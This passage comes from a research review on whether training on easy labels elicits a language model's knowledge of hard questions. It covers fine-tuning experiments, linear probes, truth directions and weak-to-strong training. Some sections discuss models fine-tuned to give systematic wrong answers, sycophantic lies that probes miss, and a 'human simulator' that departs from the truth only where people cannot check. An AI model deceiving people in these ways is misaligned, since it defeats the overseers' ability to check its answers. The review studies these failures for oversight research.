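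| Test puzzles | Fine-tuned on easy puzzles, compared with zero-shot |
|---|---|
| All ratings | Better, even with a cutoff of 800 |
| Moderately above the cutoff | Generally better, often up to a rating of 1500 or more |
| 2000 and above | About the same or slightly worse |

This pattern was broadly similar across model sizes, which the researchers examined in detail for cutoffs of 900 and 1200. With the 1200 cutoff, the benefit often extended at least 300 points past the training range, a gap that would divide a human player's odds of success by about 5.6. If training on hard puzzles helps at all, the SGR on the hardest puzzles would be zero or negative.

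A lack of skill can't explain why some models fell below their zero-shot scores, because they had solved more of these puzzles before training. Fine-tuning must have suppressed or damaged some of their existing ability. For example, if most easy puzzles reward an immediate capture or checkmate, training on them could make a model overlook quieter moves. Fine-tuning also supplied far more information than ten examples would. If a position has about 30 legal moves, a label carries up to five bits, so 50,000 labels carry up to 250,000 bits, which is enough to teach a model new habits.

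### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues carried out a more systematic test with ten levels of difficulty on each of six datasets. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, which educational testers use to work out the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. Their students were thousands of language models whose answers appear on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models. They used the simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model:

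P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units above and 12% at two units below. The Elo system uses the same curve, with 400 rating points equal to about 2.3 of these units. Fitting the Rasch model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed right and wrong answers.

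The formula assumes a single order of difficulty, so a question with a lower β than another is easier for every model, whatever that model learned in pretraining. When every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by β gives the same order as ranking them by how many models got each one right.

Fuller versions of item response theory allow for guessing, or for some questions separating strong and weak models more sharply than others. Kordi and colleagues tried several, but some of the results made little sense, such as placing questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the scale. The Rasch ranking barely changed when it was computed from a random quarter of the models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the full set. This check would not reveal a bias that most of the leaderboard's models share.

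The researchers ranked each dataset separately and divided it into ten equal bins:

| Dataset | Content | Models used for ranking | Questions | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 5,611 | 1,170 | 117 |
| BBH | A mixture of reasoning tasks | 4,354 | 5,250 | 525 |
| GSM8k | Arithmetic word problems | 5,870 | 1,319 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 4,359 | 12,032 | about 1,203 |
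| MATH | Competition problems, hardest level only | 4,437 | 1,324 | about 132 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories | 4,433 | 756 | about 76 |

They then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, four from the Qwen2.5 family and three from Llama 3. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests and answer questions. Each training run used a single bin, went through it five times and updated all the weights. With eight examples per update, this came to about 48 updates for a MuSR bin and 750 for an MMLU-Pro bin. They tested the resulting model on the other nine bins and subtracted its zero-shot score.

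Training usually helped most on neighbouring bins, and the gains shrank as the difficulty gap widened. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but much worse from about the middle of the scale upwards. Over large gaps, scores sometimes fell below zero-shot scores. This happened in both directions; for example, models trained on the hardest BBH questions got worse at easy ones. The pattern was broadly consistent across the seven models, with exceptions for some datasets. ARC showed almost no gain from any training bin. On GSM8k, the Qwen models generalized moderately well, while the Llama models hardly generalized from most bins.

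The results form a grid, with training bins down the side and test bins across the top. Along a row, the training data stay the same while the test questions get harder, so a decline is ambiguous, because hard questions may leave less room for any kind of training to help. The decline that matters for elicitation is down a column, where only the training data change. The largest gains cluster around the diagonal, so gains tend to shrink down the columns as well as along the rows.

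The grid has no diagonal entries because each training run used every question in its bin, leaving no new questions of the same difficulty for a test. Without those entries, there is no hard-label ceiling from which to calculate an SGR. The closest substitute is to compare distant bins with neighbouring ones.

### How human and model-based scales differ

Kordi and colleagues also compared their ranking with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scales put the questions in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 in GSM8k but −0.08 in MATH, and answer length correlated at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. The MATH figures may be lower than for the full dataset, since the leaderboard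 used only the hardest level of MATH.

A question's grade level and its difficulty bin can be far apart. One third-grade question in ARC asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that it speeds up, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong, and the question falls in the hardest of the ten bins. An eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams falls in the easiest bin.

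People may not agree on which questions are harder either. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng et al., 2024) asked volunteers which of two questions was harder. Many found this difficult for ARC questions but not for GSM8k problems. The chess study had GPT-4 compare questions in the same way. GPT-4's rankings agreed fairly well with human ratings on mathematics, but less well with other measures on some language tasks. It tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though extra context can make a question easier.

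When two difficulty scales are weakly correlated, a large gap on one corresponds to a much smaller gap on the other. If an experimenter compares the easiest and hardest 30% of questions on a human scale, as Hase and colleagues did for question length, and the scale is normally distributed, the two groups are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average. On a second scale, they are only about 1.3 standard deviations apart if the correlation is 0.56, and about 0.5 if it is 0.2. The easiest and hardest 10% of questions on a normally distributed scale are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average.

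So Hase and colleagues may have found such strong generalization partly because their easy and hard questions were not very different for the models. The same arithmetic applies to Kordi and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.2, even their two extreme bins would be only 0.7 standard deviations apart on the human scale, so we can learn little from their results about generalization between third grade and college.

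This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery with their model-based measure of difficulty. The two studies also differ in the kind of model, the number of labels, the training method and the baseline. Still, asking how well models generalize from easy to hard questions only makes sense if we specify the measure of difficulty. For scalable oversight, the relevant measure is how hard it is for people to label a question correctly. A measure based on how the model solves the question would probably better predict whether training will transfer, but grade levels and counts of correct answers don't show how the model solves it.

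### Other models and larger training sets

Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern a year before Kordi and colleagues. They divided the training data into seven levels of difficulty and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8k and on math competition problems. They also took a small model trained on chess games and fine-tuned it on Lichess puzzles. They subtracted from each score the score of a model trained on the same number of questions of mixed difficulty. This removes most of any effect that all fine-tuning has, such as teaching the answer format or doing some general damage.

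The gains were still largest when the training and test questions were about equally difficult, though they extended across wider gaps for the chess model. The difficulty of the competition problems was measured by the share of students who solved them, so the shrinking of gains over wider gaps is not limited to difficulty scales based on language models.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used newer base models, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The researchers measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution and trained on between 1,000 and 128,000 problems from one range of lengths at a time. For a given number of problems, an intermediate difficulty produced the best average score on three mathematics tests. The best difficulty rose as they added training data, and the stronger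 model benefited from a wider range of difficulties.

Their controlled experiment is more informative. They generated arithmetic word problems with known numbers of operations and first familiarised the smaller model with the task by training it on 2,000 problems at each level from two to eight operations. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 or 10,000 problems at a single level (6, 10 or 14 operations) and tested it on problems with 2 to 20. Training on relatively easy problems improved its results on easy problems but worsened them on harder ones. Training on too few very hard problems lowered its scores at every level.

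Liu and colleagues explain their results with a bound on the test loss. One term in the bound shrinks with more training data. Another is proportional to the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test problems, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They suggest that harder training data reduces the second term by covering more of the difficult test problems.

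Total variation distance doesn't explain why training on easy problems hurts performance on hard ones in the controlled experiment. The test contains equal numbers of problems from 19 levels, so training on any one level covers 1/19 of the test, and the distance is 18/19 whether the training problems have 6 operations or 14. The theory would need a measure that accounts for how many operations separate the easy problems from the hard ones.

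Other training methods give different results. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH scored 29.0% on level 4. When the training also included levels 4 and 5, the score fell to 24.9%. A small model seldom solves such hard problems, so it may produce too few correct answers to reinforce. If so, the model's existing ability limits how much it can gain from hard training problems, as elicitation would suggest.

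By contrast, *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that a mixture of difficulties generally works better than very easy or very hard problems alone. It studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's predictions about them. However, the easy problems, hard problems and mixture came from different datasets, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the result.

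### Possible causes of the declines

Elicitation can't help a model much if its performance already reflects nearly all of its knowledge. This plausibly explains why Kordi and colleagues found no gain on ARC, since instruction-tuned models have already been trained extensively to answer questions. It can't explain the results on MMLU-Pro. Training on a neighbouring bin improved scores there, so the models still had room to improve, but training on a distant bin didn't produce that gain. The explanation also doesn't apply to the chess experiment, which used base models.

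Small samples are a serious problem for some datasets. If fine-tuning changes whether the answer is right on 20% of questions, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points for a MuSR bin and 4 for an ARC bin. Each grid has 90 results off the diagonal, so we should expect about two to be more than two standard errors below zero by chance. Kordi and colleagues also used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. On MMLU-Pro, the standard error is only about 1.3 points per bin, so a consistent pattern across many bins and seven models is very unlikely to be chance.

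Damage from fine-tuning is harder to rule out. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model did much worse than it had zero-shot, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen and Llama models. Those models probably solved fewer of the hardest problems, so the hardest bins may have kept more of the harmful original solutions. The tests also cut off each answer after 256 tokens, or word fragments, which could penalise a model for a long but correct solution.

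Damage that is the same at every difficulty can't explain why distant bins do worse than neighbouring ones, and Ding and colleagues' baseline would largely cancel it out. But damage could increase with distance, as in the earlier example from Kumar and colleagues. None of these experiments can distinguish that kind of damage from the failure of a newly learned rule.

Easy questions could also select the wrong predictor. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found evidence that this can happen, although mostly in tests that didn't vary difficulty. They trained reward models to judge which of two responses is better. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on easy pattern puzzles did fairly well on much harder ones, with 75% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. But after training on ordinary instructions, models often preferred a disobedient response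 if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

Across all their tests, the fine-tuned model chose the correct response 66% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the original model. The training labels were consistent both with choosing the response that follows the instruction and with choosing the one that resembles ordinary text. Similarly, the easiest bin may contain too few questions on which a good predictor and an adequate one would give different answers. Neither Kordi and colleagues nor the chess researchers tested this by adding easy questions of that kind.

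Another possible explanation is that the bins differ in subject as well as difficulty. BBH combines many kinds of task, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic fields. If models find some of these easier than others, neighbouring bins will share more subjects than distant ones, so training will transfer better between them. The Qwen models did generalize better on GSM8k, which contains only one kind of problem, but the Llama models did not.

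The declines refute the claim that label difficulty doesn't matter as long as the model has the knowledge. Scores below zero-shot are the clearest evidence, at least where the samples are large. The model had answered some of those questions correctly before training, so it had the necessary knowledge, and easy labels still made it worse. This is evidence against the idea that easy labels reliably select the right predictor. But it doesn't show that correct answers to hard questions come from a rule in the easy data, and a model that gets worse on hard questions has not extrapolated successfully.

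### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would use a base model and generated problems that all require the same procedure but take between 2 and 20 steps. This keeps the subject fixed and lets the researchers generate as many problems as they need. The answers should be long numbers, so that guessing doesn't work. Before any training, the researchers would sample 200 answers to each test problem. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 answers is correct. The results would divide the hard problems into those the model sometimes solves and those it apparently can't.

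The researchers would then train separate copies on problems at each level, with 10, 160 and 5,000 labels and several random seeds. They would test every copy on new problems at every level to calculate the SGR for each gap. If training at a different level changes the outcome on 10% of problems, they would need about 4,000 test problems per level to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

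Two further comparisons would help identify the cause of a decline. In the first, researchers would train the model on its own zero-shot answers to the easy problems, right or wrong. These labels add no outside information about which answers are correct, so any decline must come from the training itself. In the second, researchers would choose easy problems on which the model's sampled answers disagree, since these problems are more likely to separate its predictors.

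| Cause of the decline | Hard problems the model sometimes solves | Hard problems it apparently can't solve | Training on its own answers | Choosing easy problems where its answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy labels don't settle which existing predictor to use | Easy labels help less than hard ones | Little or no gain | Little change | The decline shrinks or disappears |
| The model extrapolates a rule imperfectly | Gains shrink with distance | Gains just beyond the training range, then a decline | Little change | Some improvement if rival rules differ on those problems |
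| Fine-tuning damages the model | Scores can fall below zero-shot | Little or no gain | A similar fall | Little improvement |

The clearest difference is in the third column. If easy labels let the model solve problems it apparently couldn't solve before, selection of an existing predictor is an unlikely explanation. Composition of existing skills would still be possible, so the researchers would also need to check whether the model could already perform each step separately.

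Liu and colleagues' controlled experiment had several of these features, including generated problems and a known range of earlier training. But they used only 50 test problems per level, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. They also didn't compare the results with training on the model's own answers or check which hard problems the model could already solve.

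## Evidence from probes

A fine-tuned model's performance on hard questions is difficult to interpret because the fine-tuning may have changed what the model can do. Linear probes avoid this problem because they leave the model's weights fixed and only take a weighted sum of its activations. Suppose a probe trained on third-grade questions picks out the right answers to college questions, including one about the entropy of an ideal gas. A weighted sum can't calculate that entropy, and third-grade labels contain no information about it. The activations must already have distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the knowledge came from pretraining.

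A probe's failure to generalize from easy to hard examples is harder to interpret than success. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may represent the knowledge in a way that a probe trained on easy labels doesn't detect. If a probe trained on hard labels succeeds where one trained on easy labels fails, the model had the knowledge, but the easy labels didn't train the probe to detect it.

### What a probe can learn by itself

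The argument from success holds only if the probe isn't doing part of the task, but a probe has thousands of weights and can learn some of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn this way in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which tag each word has.

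A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference of 26 points that Hewitt and Liang call the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single tag in the control. It still agrees that probing needs some kind of baseline.

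Memorising can't explain a probe's success on hard questions outside its training set, but the probe might have picked up a cue that works at every difficulty level, such as a tendency for the right option to be the longest. It might also build a simple rule out of features that the model represents separately. If the activations for "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" contain the size of each number, a linear probe can make the comparison itself by subtracting one from the other. That rule would not help it judge Spanish translations, so transfer between very different tasks is better evidence of elicitation than transfer to larger numbers.

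Random labels can help rule out a cue as the explanation for a probe's accuracy if researchers shuffle the real labels only among items that share the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for activations taken from different positions in a model's written reasoning, because position alone partly predicts the label. In easy-to-hard experiments, researchers could similarly shuffle labels only among answers of the same length.

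Another control is to train probes on a model with random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of probe and statements about animals. Like most of these studies, theirs reports each probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gives 0. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the pretrained model. The same control would be more informative on exam questions, where a probe could detect cues such as answer length even in a random network's activations.

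Random directions also provide a baseline. In the study described next, researchers drew ten million random probes and used the easy labels only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Some of these probes separated true from false reasonably well on hard questions, so a score modestly above 0.5 is weak evidence that training on easy labels found anything in particular.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

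Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, the error is to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 59. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models.

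The main experiment went as follows:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum, and take the easiest and hardest quarters.
2. Train a linear probe on the activations for Alice's easy questions, using correct labels.
3. Test the probe on Alice's hard questions, so that only the difficulty changes.
4. Test it on Bob's hard questions, where the model's own answers are systematically wrong.

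Step 4 is needed because, on Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe could learn to read either one, because the labels are the same for both, but the two answers differ on Bob's questions.

Training only on easy questions made the probes slightly worse on Alice's hard ones. On Bob's hard questions, the best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. It processed each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and used both sets of activations. Mallen and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions and tested on her hard ones. The floor, 0.53, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between floor and ceiling that the probe covers:

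PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

It averaged 75%, with large differences between tasks:

| Task | Basis of the model's answer for Bob | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it is in the eastern hemisphere | 92% |
| Multiplication | First digit one too high | 88% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether it contains a word such as "not" | 86% |
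| Addition | First digit one too high | 81% |
| Squaring | First digit one too high | 75% |
| Addition modulo 113 | First digit one too high | 73% |
| Subtraction | First digit one too high | 49% |
| Science questions | Whether the answer appears in an accompanying passage | 40% |

The table leaves out three tasks. For capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the ratio is meaningless, and the easy questions about city populations all had the same label.

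The results also depend on which layer's activations the probe reads. Early layers contained little usable information. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually kept tracking the truth on Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's wrong answers instead. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions still reached 0.862 in the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's, so the truth was still readable there. Probes trained on the same labels can therefore track the truth in one layer and the model's output in another, even though the truth is readable in both.

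Mallen and colleagues choose a layer without using labels for hard questions. They take the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC on easy questions is at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to its best value at any layer. If the best is 0.95, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.9275. They proposed this rule partly because they had seen that middle layers transferred better, so their results may slightly overstate how well it works.

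This is good evidence that probes trained on easy labels can recover knowledge a model has but doesn't report. It is weaker evidence about base models, because the fine-tuning included correct answers to Alice's hard questions. Training on this kind of question may have made the truth unusually easy for a probe to read.

### Truth directions

A probe that works on many subjects may be reading a general feature of true statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in the Llama-2 models using simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." Their preferred probe subtracts the average activations for false statements, μ⁻, from the average for true ones, μ⁺:

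θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is a candidate truth direction. A statement whose activations lie further along it counts as more likely to be true.

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on comparisons of two numbers classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. A probe that had only learned to subtract one number from another could not have done this.

The probes might instead have measured how predictable the text was. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements, where plausible text is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70b gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. For negated statements about translation, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was −0.89. Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements.

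They also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. When they added θ to the activations for a false statement, the model often labeled the statement true. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the effect was 0.85 for the 13-billion-parameter model, using a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations. But a direction derived from probable and improbable text had an effect of 0.70, so changing a model's answers is not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

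Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how pretraining could produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next word better if it tracks whether the preceding text is true. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer, which first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. This fits Hase's suggestion that a few correct examples get a model to answer truthfully in any subject.

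### Transfer to harder questions

If there is one truth direction for all levels of difficulty, labels for simple facts should be enough to find it. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about subjects such as animals and inventors, then tested them on 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, pairing each question's correct answer with an incorrect one. The probes generalized well, and their AUROCs were usually higher than those of probes trained on MMLU itself. That would be a supervision gap recovered (SGR) of more than 100%.

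The comparison probably overstates how well the simple statements work as training data. The MMLU probes had roughly 4,000 training items and 4,096 activations per item, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels, even random ones. A larger training set might have raised the ceiling set by these probes. Even so, the result is hard to explain without elicitation, since statements about animals contain no law or medicine.

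The practical benefit was modest. Bao and colleagues sampled the model's answers to trivia questions, and 55% were correct. Among the 80% of answers that the probe accepted, 64% were correct.

Results get much worse as the number of reasoning steps increases. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, kept the facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them. Their simplest statements place a city in a country, and harder ones give the number of cities in a list that are in a given country. A separate series uses arithmetic with one, two or three operations. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and report mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

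Probes trained on single facts worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts, at least in the middle and later layers. In some early layers, they got negated facts almost exactly backwards. They did much worse on lists of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities also did poorly on five-city lists, with an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Training on the easy labels thus gave only 22% of the improvement over chance that training on the hard labels gave (0.07/0.32). The activations contained considerable information about whether the count was right, but the probe trained on easy labels used little of it.

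Arithmetic failed for a different reason. A probe trained on statements with two operations stayed below 0.65 on those with three. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59. This suggests that, at the end of the statement, the model held little information about correctness that a linear probe could read, whichever labels it was trained on. The model might have solved these problems if it had been able to write out intermediate steps. In both results, harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

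Researchers disagree about whether these failures mean there are many unrelated truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes from different tasks usually point in very different directions and transfer only when their directions are similar. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that the angle between two probes is misleading, because activations vary a lot along some axes and hardly at all along others. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the two probes give nearly identical scores. Weighting each axis by its variance raises the similarity to 0.998. In their experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, this weighted similarity explained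 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

Ying, Hase and colleagues tested probes on five kinds of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to match what a user claims to believe. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a general direction existed, but labels from a single kind of truth were not enough to identify it.

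The training that turns a base model into an assistant may be one reason that probes trained on ordinary truths detect sycophantic lies poorly. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. Probes trained on the sycophancy data itself scored above 0.95 in the chat version, so its activations still contained the information needed to detect the lies.

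### When another feature is more salient than truth

Most of these tests use tidy data in which truth is the main thing that varies. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's "x is larger than y" statements and tested it on mathematics problems and political claims, which are messier. They also tested unsupervised methods, including prompting the model with labels it had generated itself.

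For the mathematics test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8k problem. The task was to say which was better. They then added a distracting feature to one solution chosen at random:

| Added feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt agrees with the solution | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
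| A change of tense | Within 2 points of the original |

None of these features is related to which solution is correct. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient feature, roughly the one that stands out most in the model's activations.

A small calculation shows how salience could cause this. Let a probe's score be *t* + 0.3*r*, where *t* is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and *r* is the professor's opinion. The size comparisons never mention a professor, so training on them does not remove the 0.3*r* term. If *r* is 1 or −1, the probe is always right, because *t* is larger than 0.3*r*. If *r* is 5 or −5, 0.3*r* is larger, and the probe follows the professor whenever the two conflict. A professor who chooses at random is wrong half the time, so the probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though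 the model's knowledge of mathematics has not changed.

Political statements have salient features besides accuracy, such as political leaning. Canavan and colleagues used comments checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for accuracy and leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the size-comparison probe's answers matched its leaning better than its accuracy. The same was true of every other method without labels for the task, except those that combined many probes derived from the main axes of variation in the activations. On a set of online comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the probe's answers matched whether it was toxic at least as well.

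A related problem arises with questions that have no definite answer. The researchers mixed GSM8k solutions with statements of political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the values. They measured this as relative confidence, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

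relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(both together)

This measure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% if the political scores all equal the mathematics average. With Llama 3.1 70B, it was below 60% for every method that lacked labels for the task, though some had AUROCs above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores have two-thirds the variance of the mathematics scores.

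The measure also falls when a method gives the two subjects different average scores, as some methods without any labels did. Others were overconfident. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports in its summary that prompting with self-generated labels ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. The size-comparison probe was also limited by its training set, where every statement is definitely true or definitely false, so there are no examples of questions on which it should be unsure. A probe trained with labels for both subjects did much better, which suggests that the activations distinguish settled questions from open ones.

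The size comparisons are an extremely narrow training set, so the experiment may understate how well a probe trained on a broad collection of easy questions would do. In preliminary tests, however, adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets made little difference. Also training the probe on unlabelled hard questions, by rewarding it for giving opposite answers to a claim and its negation, helped only sometimes.

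### Knowledge that easy labels don't select

Elicitation requires that the model has the knowledge and that easy labels select it. Probes often find the knowledge, even with very simple classifiers. Whether easy labels select it varies between experiments, even with the same model and facts.

The two-city probe failed on longer lists even though a linear probe could read much of the answer there, so its failure doesn't show that the model had to learn a new rule. More varied labels can help in such cases, as they did for Ying and colleagues, but they can't help a probe find the result of a calculation that the model never carried out.

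Finding an answer in a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along the general truth direction they had found, its preference for correct answers to factual questions fell slightly. Pushing along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased that preference. A probe that reads a model's knowledge well may therefore not be a good guide to improving its answers.

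### Reporting what people would say

A prediction of what people would say is especially hard to distinguish from the truth. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called a predictor of this kind a human simulator in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. A model trained on human writing is likely to represent people's opinions, including their mistakes. A human simulator and a truthful predictor give the same answers on easy questions, where people are right, but differ on questions that people get wrong.

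More labels on easy questions can't help here, unlike in the earlier example with two predictors, because these two never disagree on an easy question. The probe will be perfectly accurate on easy questions with either predictor, and which one it learns depends on which is more salient or on how the training works.

Standard easy-to-hard experiments can't detect a human simulator either, because the known answers to their hard questions come from people. A predictor of what a chemistry professor would say answers college chemistry questions correctly. It would fail only on questions that professors also get wrong, and nobody has an answer key for those. A method could therefore achieve a high SGR on exams without ever revealing anything people don't already believe.

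Research on truth directions has not ruled out this possibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture a mixture of the two. Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation would also apply to common beliefs, since a text that repeats one popular myth may well repeat others.

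Two experiments come closer to testing whether probes track truth or what the context makes expected. The middle-layer probes in Mallen and colleagues' models mostly tracked the truth even when the prompt called for Bob's mistakes, so they weren't just predicting what the named person would say. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements, and scored probes by whether they ranked the false statements above true ones. On this test, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked expectations would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

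In both experiments, the prompt indicates that something unusual is going on. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use a single mechanism everywhere, one that departs from the truth only where people can't check. Their method for flagging untrustworthy answers learns what the activations look like on Alice's easy questions and then looks for departures from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It would not help with a single-mechanism model, because if the model always predicts human opinion, its activations may not depart from the pattern.

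Researchers can rule out the crudest human simulators by including popular misconceptions among the easy questions. For example, if the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is labeled false, that label counts against a predictor of popular opinion, but not against a predictor of expert opinion, because experts also think the claim is false. Ruling out a predictor of expert opinion would require correct labels on questions that experts get wrong.

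## Evidence from weak-to-strong training

A model trained on partly wrong labels may copy the mistakes, or it may become more accurate than its labels. Weak-to-strong training tests which of these happens. A small model, the supervisor, answers the training questions and gets some of them wrong. A larger model, the student, trains on those answers. Researchers then grade both models against the correct answers. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

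In easy-to-hard training, all the labels are correct, but none are for hard questions. In weak-to-strong training, the labels cover every level of difficulty but contain errors, probably more of them on hard questions. Burns and colleagues describe easy-to-hard training as covariate shift, and their own setting as mainly noisy labels and concept shift, where the labels follow a different rule from the correct answers.

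A predictor that is always right fits clean easy labels perfectly, although other predictors may fit them just as well. Weak labels include the supervisor's mistakes, so a predictor that imitates the supervisor, mistakes included, fits them better than one that is always right. With unlimited weak labels, a student that simply fits its labels would become a copy of its supervisor.

### The performance gap recovered

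The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of the training data. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune the student on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) has the same form as for Mallen and colleagues' probes, but its floor is the supervisor's accuracy:

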